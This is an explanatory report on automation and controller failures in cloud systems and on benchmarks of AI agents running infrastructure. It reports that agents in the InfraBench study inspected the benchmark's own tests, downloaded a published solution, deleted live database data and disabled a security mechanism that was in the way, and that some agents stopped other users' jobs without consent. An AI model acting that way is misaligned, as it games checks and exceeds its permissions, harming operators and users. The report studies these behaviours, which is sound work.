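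Databases need at least one recovery action after a failure, even in a statically stable design. AWS keeps a standby copy running in another zone, but its software still has to promote the standby and redirect the database's DNS name.

### Splitting a system into cells

Cells are separate copies of a service that each handle part of its work, so a fault in one need not affect the rest. Amazon's zones follow the same principle on a larger scale. AWS installs new EC2 software in different zones on different days and designs EC2 to keep network traffic within a zone.

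AWS justifies this separation with a calculation. Suppose one of three zones has a fault that health checks cannot detect. If a request passes through two services and each picks a zone at random, the request has a 4/9 chance (2/3 × 2/3) of avoiding the bad zone. If the second service always runs in the same zone as the first, the chance is 2/3. With five services, the chance is 13 percent if each picks a zone at random and 67 percent if they all run in the same zone.

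For this reason, AWS built its NAT gateway, which connects private machines to the internet, as a separate service in each zone. Customers who use several zones have to set up several gateways and routing tables, and AWS has more environments to manage. AWS considers the extra work worthwhile for basic network components but uses the simpler regional design for most other services.

Small cells also need more spare capacity in total because they can't share it. If requests arrive independently at an average of 10,000 a second, the number typically varies by about 100 from second to second. A reserve of three times that variation is 300 requests a second, or 3 percent. Ten separate cells that each receive 1,000 requests a second need a reserve of about 95 each, which adds up to about 950, or 9.5 percent.

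Dividing a service into cells does not contain a fault in anything the cells share. Microsoft's faulty security job reached many regions in February 2026, and AWS had to switch off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region because they all ran the same code. A bug could affect all of DynamoDB's new cells if engineers deployed the faulty code to every cell at once.

### Coordinating several controllers

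The simplest form of coordination is to let only one controller change each setting. This stops controllers from overwriting each other's changes, but it would not have prevented the conflict between the two energy savers. One controlled the processor speed and the other the number of servers, and they conflicted because both affected the same measurement.

A hierarchy gives some controllers authority over others. *A language for feedback loops in self-adaptive systems* (2018) describes layers of loops that work on different time scales, each managing the one below it. A lower loop might repair faults using a set of strategies, while a slower loop above it replaces strategies that have stopped working.

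The slower loop should wait until the faster one has settled. If the fast loop halves its error at every step, only 3 percent of the error remains after five steps, so a slow loop that acts every fifth step responds to nearly the final result. This delays the response to any problem that only the slow loop can solve. Different speeds alone are also not enough. The energy-saving controllers would have drifted towards the same wasteful state at any speed unless the slower one had also set the faster one's target.

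In arbitration, a separate component, the arbiter, decides which control loop may act. *Model-Driven Engineering of Self-Adaptive Software with EUREMA* (2018) discusses one scheme in which only one loop may operate at a time. This prevents simultaneous changes, but an urgent repair may have to wait for a routine adjustment. Engineers also have to decide in advance whether the loops should stop or act freely if the arbiter fails.

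In a public cloud, customers and the provider often cannot or will not share information about their controllers. *WASL* (Pervaiz, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore regulates only how fast each controller adapts. In the paper's example, an application adds threads just as the machine raises its processor speed. Response times fall further than either controller predicted, so both cut back, and performance becomes worse than either controller's target. With WASL, each controller compares the predicted result with the measured one and makes smaller adjustments when the difference is large.

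Pervaiz and colleagues tested WASL on five applications and three kinds of controller, alongside another controller that managed the machine. Tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, was up to 84 percent lower than without coordination and about the same as with central control. WASL works only if each controller's software calls it. Its smaller adjustments may also delay the response to a real surge, and they can't help when no setting meets both of two targets.

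### Proving that a controller reaches its goal

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), present a tool for proving that a Kubernetes controller will eventually do its job. Kivi, the tool by Liu and colleagues, searches a model of several controllers for conflicts, whereas Anvil checks the code of one controller. The property it proves is

$$\forall d.\; \Box\big(\Box\, \mathit{desire}(d) \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box\, \mathit{match}(d)\big)$$

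Here d describes the desired state, □ means "from now on" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula means that if the desired state stops changing, the system will eventually match it and keep matching it.

A typical violation involves ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. Its controller creates a network service, then a configuration file, then the servers. Suppose the controller crashes after creating the network service. When it restarts, it finds that service, treats its presence as a sign that the configuration file exists too, and never creates the file. Running the controller again doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake.

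The first part of the proof shows that crashes, failed requests and conflicting changes eventually stop. The second shows that, once they have stopped, the controller reaches the desired state from any starting point, including the half-finished state above.

Sun and colleagues wrote and verified three controllers with features similar to those of widely used ones. Each took about two and a half months of one person's work. Together they have 3,940 lines of working code and almost 24,000 lines of proof. One verified controller took about twice as long per run as the unverified version, but this was less than 1 percent of the total time needed for the change.

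The effort uncovered serious bugs. A naming rule copied from the official controller for RabbitMQ, a messaging program, could give two RabbitMQ clusters the same name for a network service. The controller then kept changing that service to suit each cluster in turn. Sun and colleagues discovered this oscillation because it made the proof impossible. They also found a crash bug that extensive testing had missed in an existing ZooKeeper controller.

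The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the environment:

- Any number of crashes and failed requests may occur, but they eventually stop.
- Kubernetes' own controllers behave as the model describes and eventually stop interfering. Other companies' controllers are not in the model, so the proof does not rule out conflicts with them.
- The descriptions of outside software are correct, as are the proof checker, the compiler and the operating system.

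The property also has no time limit, so a controller that takes a week to repair a service satisfies it. And it does not rule out every harmful action along the way. For RabbitMQ, the researchers had to prove separately that the controller never reduces the number of servers, because doing so could lose data.

Sun and colleagues found one bug in almost 1,000 functional tests of the three controllers and none in more than 800 crash tests. The bug arose from a wrong assumption, as their description of ZooKeeper did not cover certain faulty configurations.

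Testing alone takes less work because most companies could use it on their existing controllers without rewriting them. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) describes Sieve, a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the system and checks whether the controller recovers. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, and only 3.5 percent of its reports were false alarms, but testing can't show that no bugs remain.

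### Disconnecting a runaway controller

Proofs and tests can miss a harmful loop that develops only after a software update or configuration change. *AdaptGuard* (Heo and Abdelzaher, 2009) describes a safeguard that works while the system is running and needs no model of it in advance. The safeguard tries to recognize approaching instability, identify the controller responsible and disconnect it. A simple open-loop controller, which applies cautious settings without reacting to the results, then takes over until further notice.

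Such a guard could have helped with the autoscaler that shrank an overloaded fleet. When processor use stayed at 25 percent after the autoscaler had removed servers several times, the guard could have disconnected it and kept a fixed, generous number of servers running.

Heo and Abdelzaher tested AdaptGuard by injecting software faults into systems with typical controllers, and reported that it worked. *Performance composability* (Heo, 2011) describes further experiments on 18 machines. In one case, a controller that limited incoming requests interacted badly with a Linux mechanism that prevents a machine from spending all its time on network traffic. These results show the approach is feasible, but the researchers chose the scenarios, and a company's systems have many more loops to distinguish.

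The fallback uses a fixed number of servers, which cannot adjust to demand, so a false alarm during a surge would disconnect the autoscaler just when the service needed it. Keeping more spare capacity reduces the risk of having too few servers but costs more money.

### When people have to take over

When automation fails or somebody disconnects it, people have to do its work, and they may do it badly. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who therefore get the hardest cases with the least practice.

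Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. In studies of plant operators, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. But people lose their sense of how much to adjust and when if they don't use it. A former expert who has only watched the automation for years may therefore make the process oscillate when taking over.

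Knowing the current situation matters as much as skill. Operators who controlled a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't get that preparation.

Watching automation is a poor substitute for using it. Even highly motivated people can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as when an autoscaler adds servers to make up for a program that is slowing down. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also thought nobody could check the decisions of a faster, better-informed computer in real time, a problem for permission gates that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions.

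Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short part of each shift or by using a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. This training is expensive, and the most reliable automation may need the most of it because it gives operators the least experience. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and did not test these remedies, but the engineers who had never edited DynamoDB's DNS records by hand had the lack of experience she described.

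Whether people can take over depends on how much time they have. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was feasible if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that a plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

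### An off switch that works during an outage

Stopping a controller was an important part of repairing several of the outages described above. An off switch is useful only if engineers can reach it while other systems are down. AWS's *Static stability* advises keeping control planes out of the recovery path, because the most reliable recovery methods require the fewest changes. A switch that needs the company's usual login service, DNS or main database may fail when they do. A separate network connection and emergency login avoid this, but they give attackers another way in.

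Engineers also need information that stays available during an outage. Slack lost its dashboards when its network failed. Bainbridge reported a suggestion that industrial plants connect their most important displays directly to the process and use computer displays only for details. A cloud company could similarly keep a few basic measurements on a separate system.

They also have to know which controller to stop. Microsoft's engineers took more than three hours to find and disable the job that had blocked storage accounts in February 2026. A log of every automatic change and the controller that made it would shorten such a search.

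A controller that has been turned off has to stay off. Reddit's engineers had stopped their autoscaler before the 2016 outage, but Puppet restarted it. The off setting therefore has to override any software that restarts programs. It should also let the controller finish or undo a change already under way, because a half-finished change can be worse than either the old state or the new one.

If a controller can't read the switch, it has to treat the switch as either on or off. Treating it as off is safer for deletions and shutdowns, but a fault in the switch would then stop all automatic repairs. One compromise is to let controllers still add capacity but not remove it.

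When engineers switch a controller back on, it may try to do hours of postponed work at once. To prevent this, they can first discard outdated tasks and then raise the controller's permitted rate in stages. They can rehearse the procedure on an ordinary day, when the service has enough spare capacity to survive a mistake.

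## How well do AI agents run infrastructure today?

In tests, AI agents fix most faults that arrive one at a time, but very few when about sixty arrive within an hour. Evidence from live services is scarce because most agents still only investigate problems or advise the people who fix them.

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live services running. An SRE agent does this work using a language model and tools for querying and changing a system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as a return, with modern tools, to Kephart and Chess's goal of self-management.

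### A language model in the control loop

Suppose an online shop's pages become slow soon after a software update. In the monitoring step of the MAPE-K loop, the agent reads the alert and looks up recent changes. In the analysis step, it forms several possible explanations and chooses logs, measurements or request traces that could distinguish between them. It then plans a repair, such as switching off the new feature, and executes it by calling a tool. If the pages are still slow, it revises its diagnosis and repeats the loop. The shared knowledge is what the model learned in training, the company's written procedures and the agent's own notes.

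An SRE agent chooses what to read and what to change, whereas an autoscaler always reads the same measurements and can only change the number of servers. The agent can therefore respond to faults that nobody has written a rule for. But engineers can't calculate its gain in advance as they can for an autoscaler, and it may respond differently when the same alert recurs.

### What agents may do without approval

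Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent can investigate an incident on its own. AWS advises customers to give it only the read-only permissions that investigations require. It needs further permissions to change anything. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), created in June and revised in August, grants them for "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes that a person has approved.

According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses before such a change until a person approves or rejects it. The user guide, as quoted in the consultancy Classmethod's blog post *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, adds that the customer's permissions limit what the agent can do. Even within those limits, every change needs approval at the time, and the approval covers only that operation. Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure SRE Agent.

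An approval step helps only if the person approving the action understands it. Bainbridge doubted that people could check a computer that is faster and better informed than they are, and the same doubt applies here. Waiting for an engineer also delays urgent repairs.

Research systems also rarely make changes themselves. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models and classified each by what it had done in its evaluation, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change a system, both within narrow limits. The evidence for one of those two came from a user study, and the evidence for the other came from experiments on test systems. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service that measured both recovery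 and harm, so most of the evidence on how well agents repair systems comes from benchmarks.

### One incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in working Kubernetes clusters with simulated customers. An agent has 30 minutes to diagnose and fix each one. Many problems contain a single fault, such as a wrong network port, but some combine several. A program checks whether the service has recovered, and a language model compares the agent's diagnosis with the true cause. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

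Every agent attempted each problem three times. The researchers then repeated the tests with minor background disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashed and restarted by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Fault fixed | Both | Fault fixed, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 76.3% |
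| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 41.9% |

Stratus is a research agent designed for this work, and four of SREGym's authors helped build it. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The average time to repair ranged from 6 minutes for Codex to 22 minutes for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, with runs that timed out counted as 30 minutes.

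Agents often fixed faults they had misdiagnosed. They succeeded in 22 to 62 percent of runs with a wrong diagnosis, either by recognizing a symptom and applying a familiar remedy or by trying something else when the failure persisted.

The disturbances made every agent's diagnoses less accurate. Agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing. Amazon's engineers made a similar mistake in October 2025, when a smaller network fault distracted them from DynamoDB's errors.

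Thirteen of the problems involved kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. On these, the three stronger agents got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 15 to 28 percent of runs. The sample is small, though, and Claude Code's result rose from 28 to 49 percent with the disturbances added, which suggests chance has a large effect on these figures.

One of the new problems is a metastable failure. Callers wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times, the service receives 3,000 requests a second, and a brief shortage of processing power starts a retry storm. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a service with that many retries is guaranteed to recover only if demand is below about 3 percent of capacity. On problems of this kind, agents reliably found the cause visible in the application's settings and request traces. They missed the resource constraint that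 interacted with it in every run but one, in which Codex found the constraint but dismissed the application's settings as a side effect.

Agents also did badly when a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to an unusually difficult day of real operations work. Each run introduces about sixty faults in an hour, at an increasing rate, and continues for another half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives the full alert history and has 110 seconds to respond. Many of the faults come from plausible changes to code or settings that passed their tests.

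For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for grouping the alerts into an incident, a third for naming the faulty service and the cause, and a third for repairing the fault. Each step counts only if the agent has completed the ones before it, and the total is scaled to 100.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods on three applications. The table shows five of them run with Kimi K2.5, along with a fixed runbook that uses no language model. Degradation is the number of failed or slow customer requests as a percentage of the number of such requests when nobody intervened.

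| Method | Changes made in three runs | Faults located | Faults repaired | Degradation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 69 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | 179 | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Orbit | 0 | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | 46 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG | 68 | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| OpsMem | 5 | 0.6% | 0% | 124.3% | 19.8 |

The runbook matches each type of alert to a scripted action, such as a restart, yet only Keep-agent scored higher. Keep-agent groups alerts using fixed rules, then calls the model once for a diagnosis and a repair plan. RAG uses the same model call but also has the model group the alerts, and it scored 18 points lower, so fixed rules worked better for grouping.

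No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of faults, or one or two per run, while they were active. The agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In one run, for example, Claude Code identified a service that had received a bad software version, but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. By the time it restored the old version, it was too late for the repair to count.

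The time limits explain part of this. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and even the fastest method had a median repair time of almost 7 minutes. In lighter tests, faults stayed until the end of the run. The ReAct agent repaired half of the faults in runs with five and 18 percent in runs with ten, compared with 0.6 percent in the main test. The lighter tests also differed in other ways, so they don't measure the effect of overlap precisely. But they suggest that the 2.4 percent reflects performance under extreme pressure more than performance in an ordinary hour.

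The results also depend on the models. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest available, with a budget of less than $8 per run. They chose inexpensive models because engineers have to process large numbers of alerts every day.

### Did the agents do more harm than nothing?

Tian and colleagues measured harm by also running the same faults without an agent and comparing how many customer requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. If 240 requests fail or are slow without an agent and 300 with one, the degradation level is 125 percent, and customers would have been better off without the agent.

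Across all methods and both models, the level ranged from 77.4 to 150.5 percent, so several agents appear to have made the service worse. RAG with Kimi K2.5 had the highest level and repaired nothing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG's level was 93.5 percent, so the choice of model made a large difference.

These figures are not very precise. Orbit changed nothing in any run, so its level should have been 100 percent, but it was 92.8 percent with one model and 98.6 percent with the other. OpsMem made only five changes, and its level was 124.3 percent. A single bad change can do a lot of damage, but ordinary variation between runs may also explain much of that result. The researchers recorded each set of faults only once without an agent. Repeating those recordings would show how much the level varies by chance.

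The agents respected the explicit prohibitions, and none tried to read protected secrets or delete the benchmark's own environment. But up to 35 percent of a method's actions affected services that weren't part of the incident.

### Repairs that leave work unfinished

A service can work again after a repair and still be in a bad state. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks whether repairs survive a restart and whether the agent cleaned up afterwards. The study tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, three times each, on systems ranging from single containers to physical machines. The agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on function, 80.9 percent on durability and 38.9 percent on cleanup.

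Durability failures typically occurred when agents changed a machine's current network settings but not the saved ones, so a restart could undo the repair. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched a central registry. Most agents didn't remove the marker showing that the incident was open, and only one of 54 cleanup checks passed. Engineers at the centre would consider the incident unfinished, but Gao and colleagues deliberately included duties that instructions seldom mention. The low figure may therefore partly reflect that the agents weren't told to do this work.

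InfraBench included much stronger models than the other two benchmarks. Claude Code completed 77.8 percent of its attempts perfectly with Claude Fable 5 and 36.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind SREGym's best results. SREGym's figures therefore probably understate what leading models can do. Even Fable 5 never completed two of the 12 tasks perfectly, with three attempts at each.

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to review the agents' 16,511 recorded commands and reported that 27 were risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the benchmark's own tests, and one agent downloaded the published solution twice. The other five were more dangerous to the system and included deleting a database's live data and switching off a security mechanism across seven machines because one of its rules was in the way. The logs were incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

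### Undoing failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed an agent that reverses any repair that makes matters worse. It works in four steps:

1. It records the current state and calculates its severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines.
2. It carries out a repair of up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates the severity again.
4. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them in reverse order.

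In one of the researchers' examples, moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so the agent restores the old version. The agent refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

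Chen and colleagues proved that after each completed repair or undo, severity is never higher than at the start. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly, that only one agent makes changes at a time, and that the system stays the same while agents are only reading. But a real failure can spread while agents are reading, and Kubernetes' own controllers may also be changing the system. The severity formula can also mislead. If a lost machine counts as much as three alerts, a repair that clears four alerts but disables a machine looks like an improvement.

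Undo also can't recall messages already sent to other systems. It might not end a metastable failure triggered by a bad repair, because restoring the old settings does not empty the queues.

On two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, Stratus fixed failures at least 1.5 times as often as previous agents. But according to Clark and colleagues, repeatedly restarting programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault. On SREGym, which has stricter checks, Stratus had a 78.5 percent success rate. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo and retry, but it did only three points better than Claude Code with the same model, and with background disturbances it did 15 points worse. Undo may still have prevented harm, but these success rates do not measure that.

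### Separating reading from writing

Many designs let one part of the agent investigate and another make changes. In Stratus, the detection and diagnosis agents have no permission to change anything, so a mistaken diagnosis does no damage until the repair agent acts on it.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles further. One component plans but can't run commands. A second runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes but can use only commands on an approved list. A fourth condenses the results for the planner.

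AOI solved 66.3 percent of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9 percent for the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of roles, but AOI also added memory and condensed its data, so the separation may explain only part of the gain. The score counts completed tasks and does not measure whether AOI avoided causing damage, and an agent on a live service rarely gets five fresh attempts.

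Some commands that seem only to read data can also change it. In one InfraBench task, an agent has to recover a database from its log of recent changes. Opening the database to inspect it can cause the software to discard that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. A gate that allowed all inspection commands would not have stopped them.

### Letting an agent decline to act

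Most agents have to choose a repair, even when every option is risky. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also call a person, wait for more evidence, or choose to do nothing.

The method estimates three risks for each possible repair: how much of the system it could affect, how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects a repair if any of these exceeds a limit, then compares the best remaining repair with calling a person. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70 percent chance of success, but the restart is much harder to reverse and affects far more of the system.

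In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A fixed runbook would have restarted it, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The method rejected the restart as too hard to reverse, closed the service's connections gradually instead, and resolved the fault in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues trained and tested the method on 1,664 faults that they injected into a ticket-booking application. Operators can set a target for how often repairs fail or make things worse.

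| Method | Faults resolved | Wrong repairs | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| New method, 20% target | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| New method, 10% target | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| New method, 5% target | 80.3% | 7.8% | 48.2% |

The wrong-repair rate exceeded the target in the last two rows, so the method does not guarantee that the rate will stay within the target. The resolved faults also include those that people fixed after the method escalated them.

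Much of the improvement comes from handing over cases. The error rates appear to cover all decisions, including those handed over. If so, with the 10 percent target, the method kept 63.5 of every 100 decisions and got 11.2 of them wrong. That is nearly 18 percent of the decisions it kept, about the same error rate as the runbook's. It still chose which cases to hand over better than the alternatives did. When Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods to hand over about 34 percent of decisions, the new one made wrong repairs in 11.4 percent of cases and the others in 13.8 to 14.8 percent.

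The method also hands fewer decisions to people when they are busy. In the simulation, it handed 27.8 percent of decisions to the engineers on duty when they were at half their maximum load, but only 2.8 percent when they were at 80 percent. This saves them from needless interruptions, but engineers are busiest during a large outage, when the method would make almost every decision without them.

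## Which of these failures carry over to AI agents?

All four mechanisms can occur with AI agents, but the evidence is stronger for three of them. In experiments, groups of language-model agents have switched between servers in unison, wasted a shared budget and acted before reading important messages. The argument that recovery can prolong a failure among agents still rests mainly on analogy with ordinary software.

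| Mechanism | More likely with agents because | Less likely with agents because | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Responses are slow and variable, and agents built on one model choose alike | An agent can wait for an earlier action to take effect | Experiments on groups, theory for single agents |
| Conflict between controllers | Permissions are broad, and nobody may be responsible for the whole | Agents can exchange messages | Experiments, mostly on office and programming tasks |
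| Action on false information | A wrong explanation can sound plausible | An agent can use context that a fixed rule ignores | Experiments and production incidents |
| Self-sustaining recovery | Investigations and repeated repairs add load | An agent can stop and call a person | Analogy |

### An agent's delay and gain

An agent's responses are slow and vary in both speed and strength, so engineers can't choose a safe gain for it as they can for an autoscaler.

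*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes these weaknesses in control engineering terms. The time a model takes to answer is a delay. A failed call to the model is like a lost message, after which the system keeps its last setting. A hallucination, meaning a plausible but wrong output, is a disturbance. Du and Chan recommend that the model adjust only goals and limits, every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. If that controller tolerates disturbances and the model's errors stay within bounds, the system should remain near its target.

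They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they found that most published systems lack a stability proof. The assumption of bounded errors is also doubtful for cloud infrastructure, because some errors, such as deleting a database, are not bounded in the way that ordering 20 extra servers is.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, treat stability as a budget that an agent's activities use up. Suppose an agent switches between control strategies. Their condition for stability is

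$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - \beta \bar{\tau}}$$

Here τₐ is the average time between switches, ν is the largest factor by which one switch can multiply the error, and γ is the rate at which errors die out between switches. The total delay from reasoning and using tools is τ̄, and β is the penalty for each second of that delay.

In one simulation without delay, the formula required at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable when the gap fell below about 1.2 seconds. If delay used up half of γ, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds. An agent that takes longer to reason therefore has to change its decisions less often.

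The more an agent system revises its goals, the less it can learn new settings without breaking the condition, and vice versa. When different agents control these two activities, no agent can check the condition alone, just as the team behind one controller could not calculate the slope product by itself. But the condition is deliberately cautious, the simulated systems had only two variables, and Eslami and Yu concede that the quantities may be hard to estimate for a language model, so engineers can't yet use the condition to set limits for a real SRE agent.

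### Agents that choose alike

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the clearest measured swings. Sixteen agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. After each round, the agents saw how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected.

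| Round | Jobs left | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

All 12 groups followed this sequence, and the last two jobs took a fourth round. Two rounds would have been enough if the agents had divided themselves between the servers. Klein and colleagues described the same herding in much simpler programs. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. The test ended when the jobs ran out, so it does not show whether agents would keep swinging between the servers under a steady stream of work.

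Hiding the counts does not always help. In another test, server A failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed its capacity as zero. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 percent of their deadlines without the counts and 20 percent with them. The counts helped because once one agent succeeded at A, the others could see that A was working again.

That shared success could still leave capacity unused. In one set of tests, nine jobs remained, A could take six and B two, and every Haiku agent chose A, leaving B's two places empty. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have done better to choose B, where it was certain to succeed, than A, where its chance was two-thirds. All nine agents made the same choice because they had the same model and the same information.

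Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. Agents using GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread themselves better across the servers and completed more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were identical. Giving agents different numbers lowers the group's gain, as Klein's false reports did, but without misleading any agent.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure, but on weaker evidence. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with 154 agents in groups of three or four. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, and the system was overloaded if requests exceeded capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two units, agents deciding by coin flip would overload the system in 31 percent of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 54 percent,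 and groups of larger models in 72.5 percent.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning make correlated choices. If the demands of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent agents. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large as it would be if the agents were independent.

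Their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. Three agents told to be optimistic overloaded a single unit of capacity in 89 percent of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Independent agents that each made a request 80 percent of the time would overload it about as often, so these agents may simply have asked too often. Agents told to be cautious caused an overload in only 25 percent of rounds.

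The comparison between large and small models is also unreliable. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions varied between the runs, and some of the models, such as GPT-3.5, were already old. Two of their figures are hard to reconcile. With four agents and two units, an overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent contributes to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent tests of large models in a category that averages 21 percent.

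### One budget, many agents

Agents that serve different people can waste a shared resource even when they can talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. Demand always exceeded supply. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

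| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the computing-budget test, each agent had to run its user's jobs overnight and could also stop other users' jobs. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the loss in group performance had other causes. One was that many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams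 grew from four agents to 16.

Unlike the two energy savers, whose every action provoked another, the agents more often lost value by waiting or by working on unimportant jobs. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. More communication did not always help. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams scored 81 percent without direct messages and 70 percent with them, counting only the runs completed under both conditions.

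Even agents with a common goal can neglect the system as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

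A single agent using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points higher than a team of one manager and eight programmers using the same model. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agent and team of the five models. Tests of a single agent therefore don't predict how a team will behave, and this difficulty defines an emergent failure.

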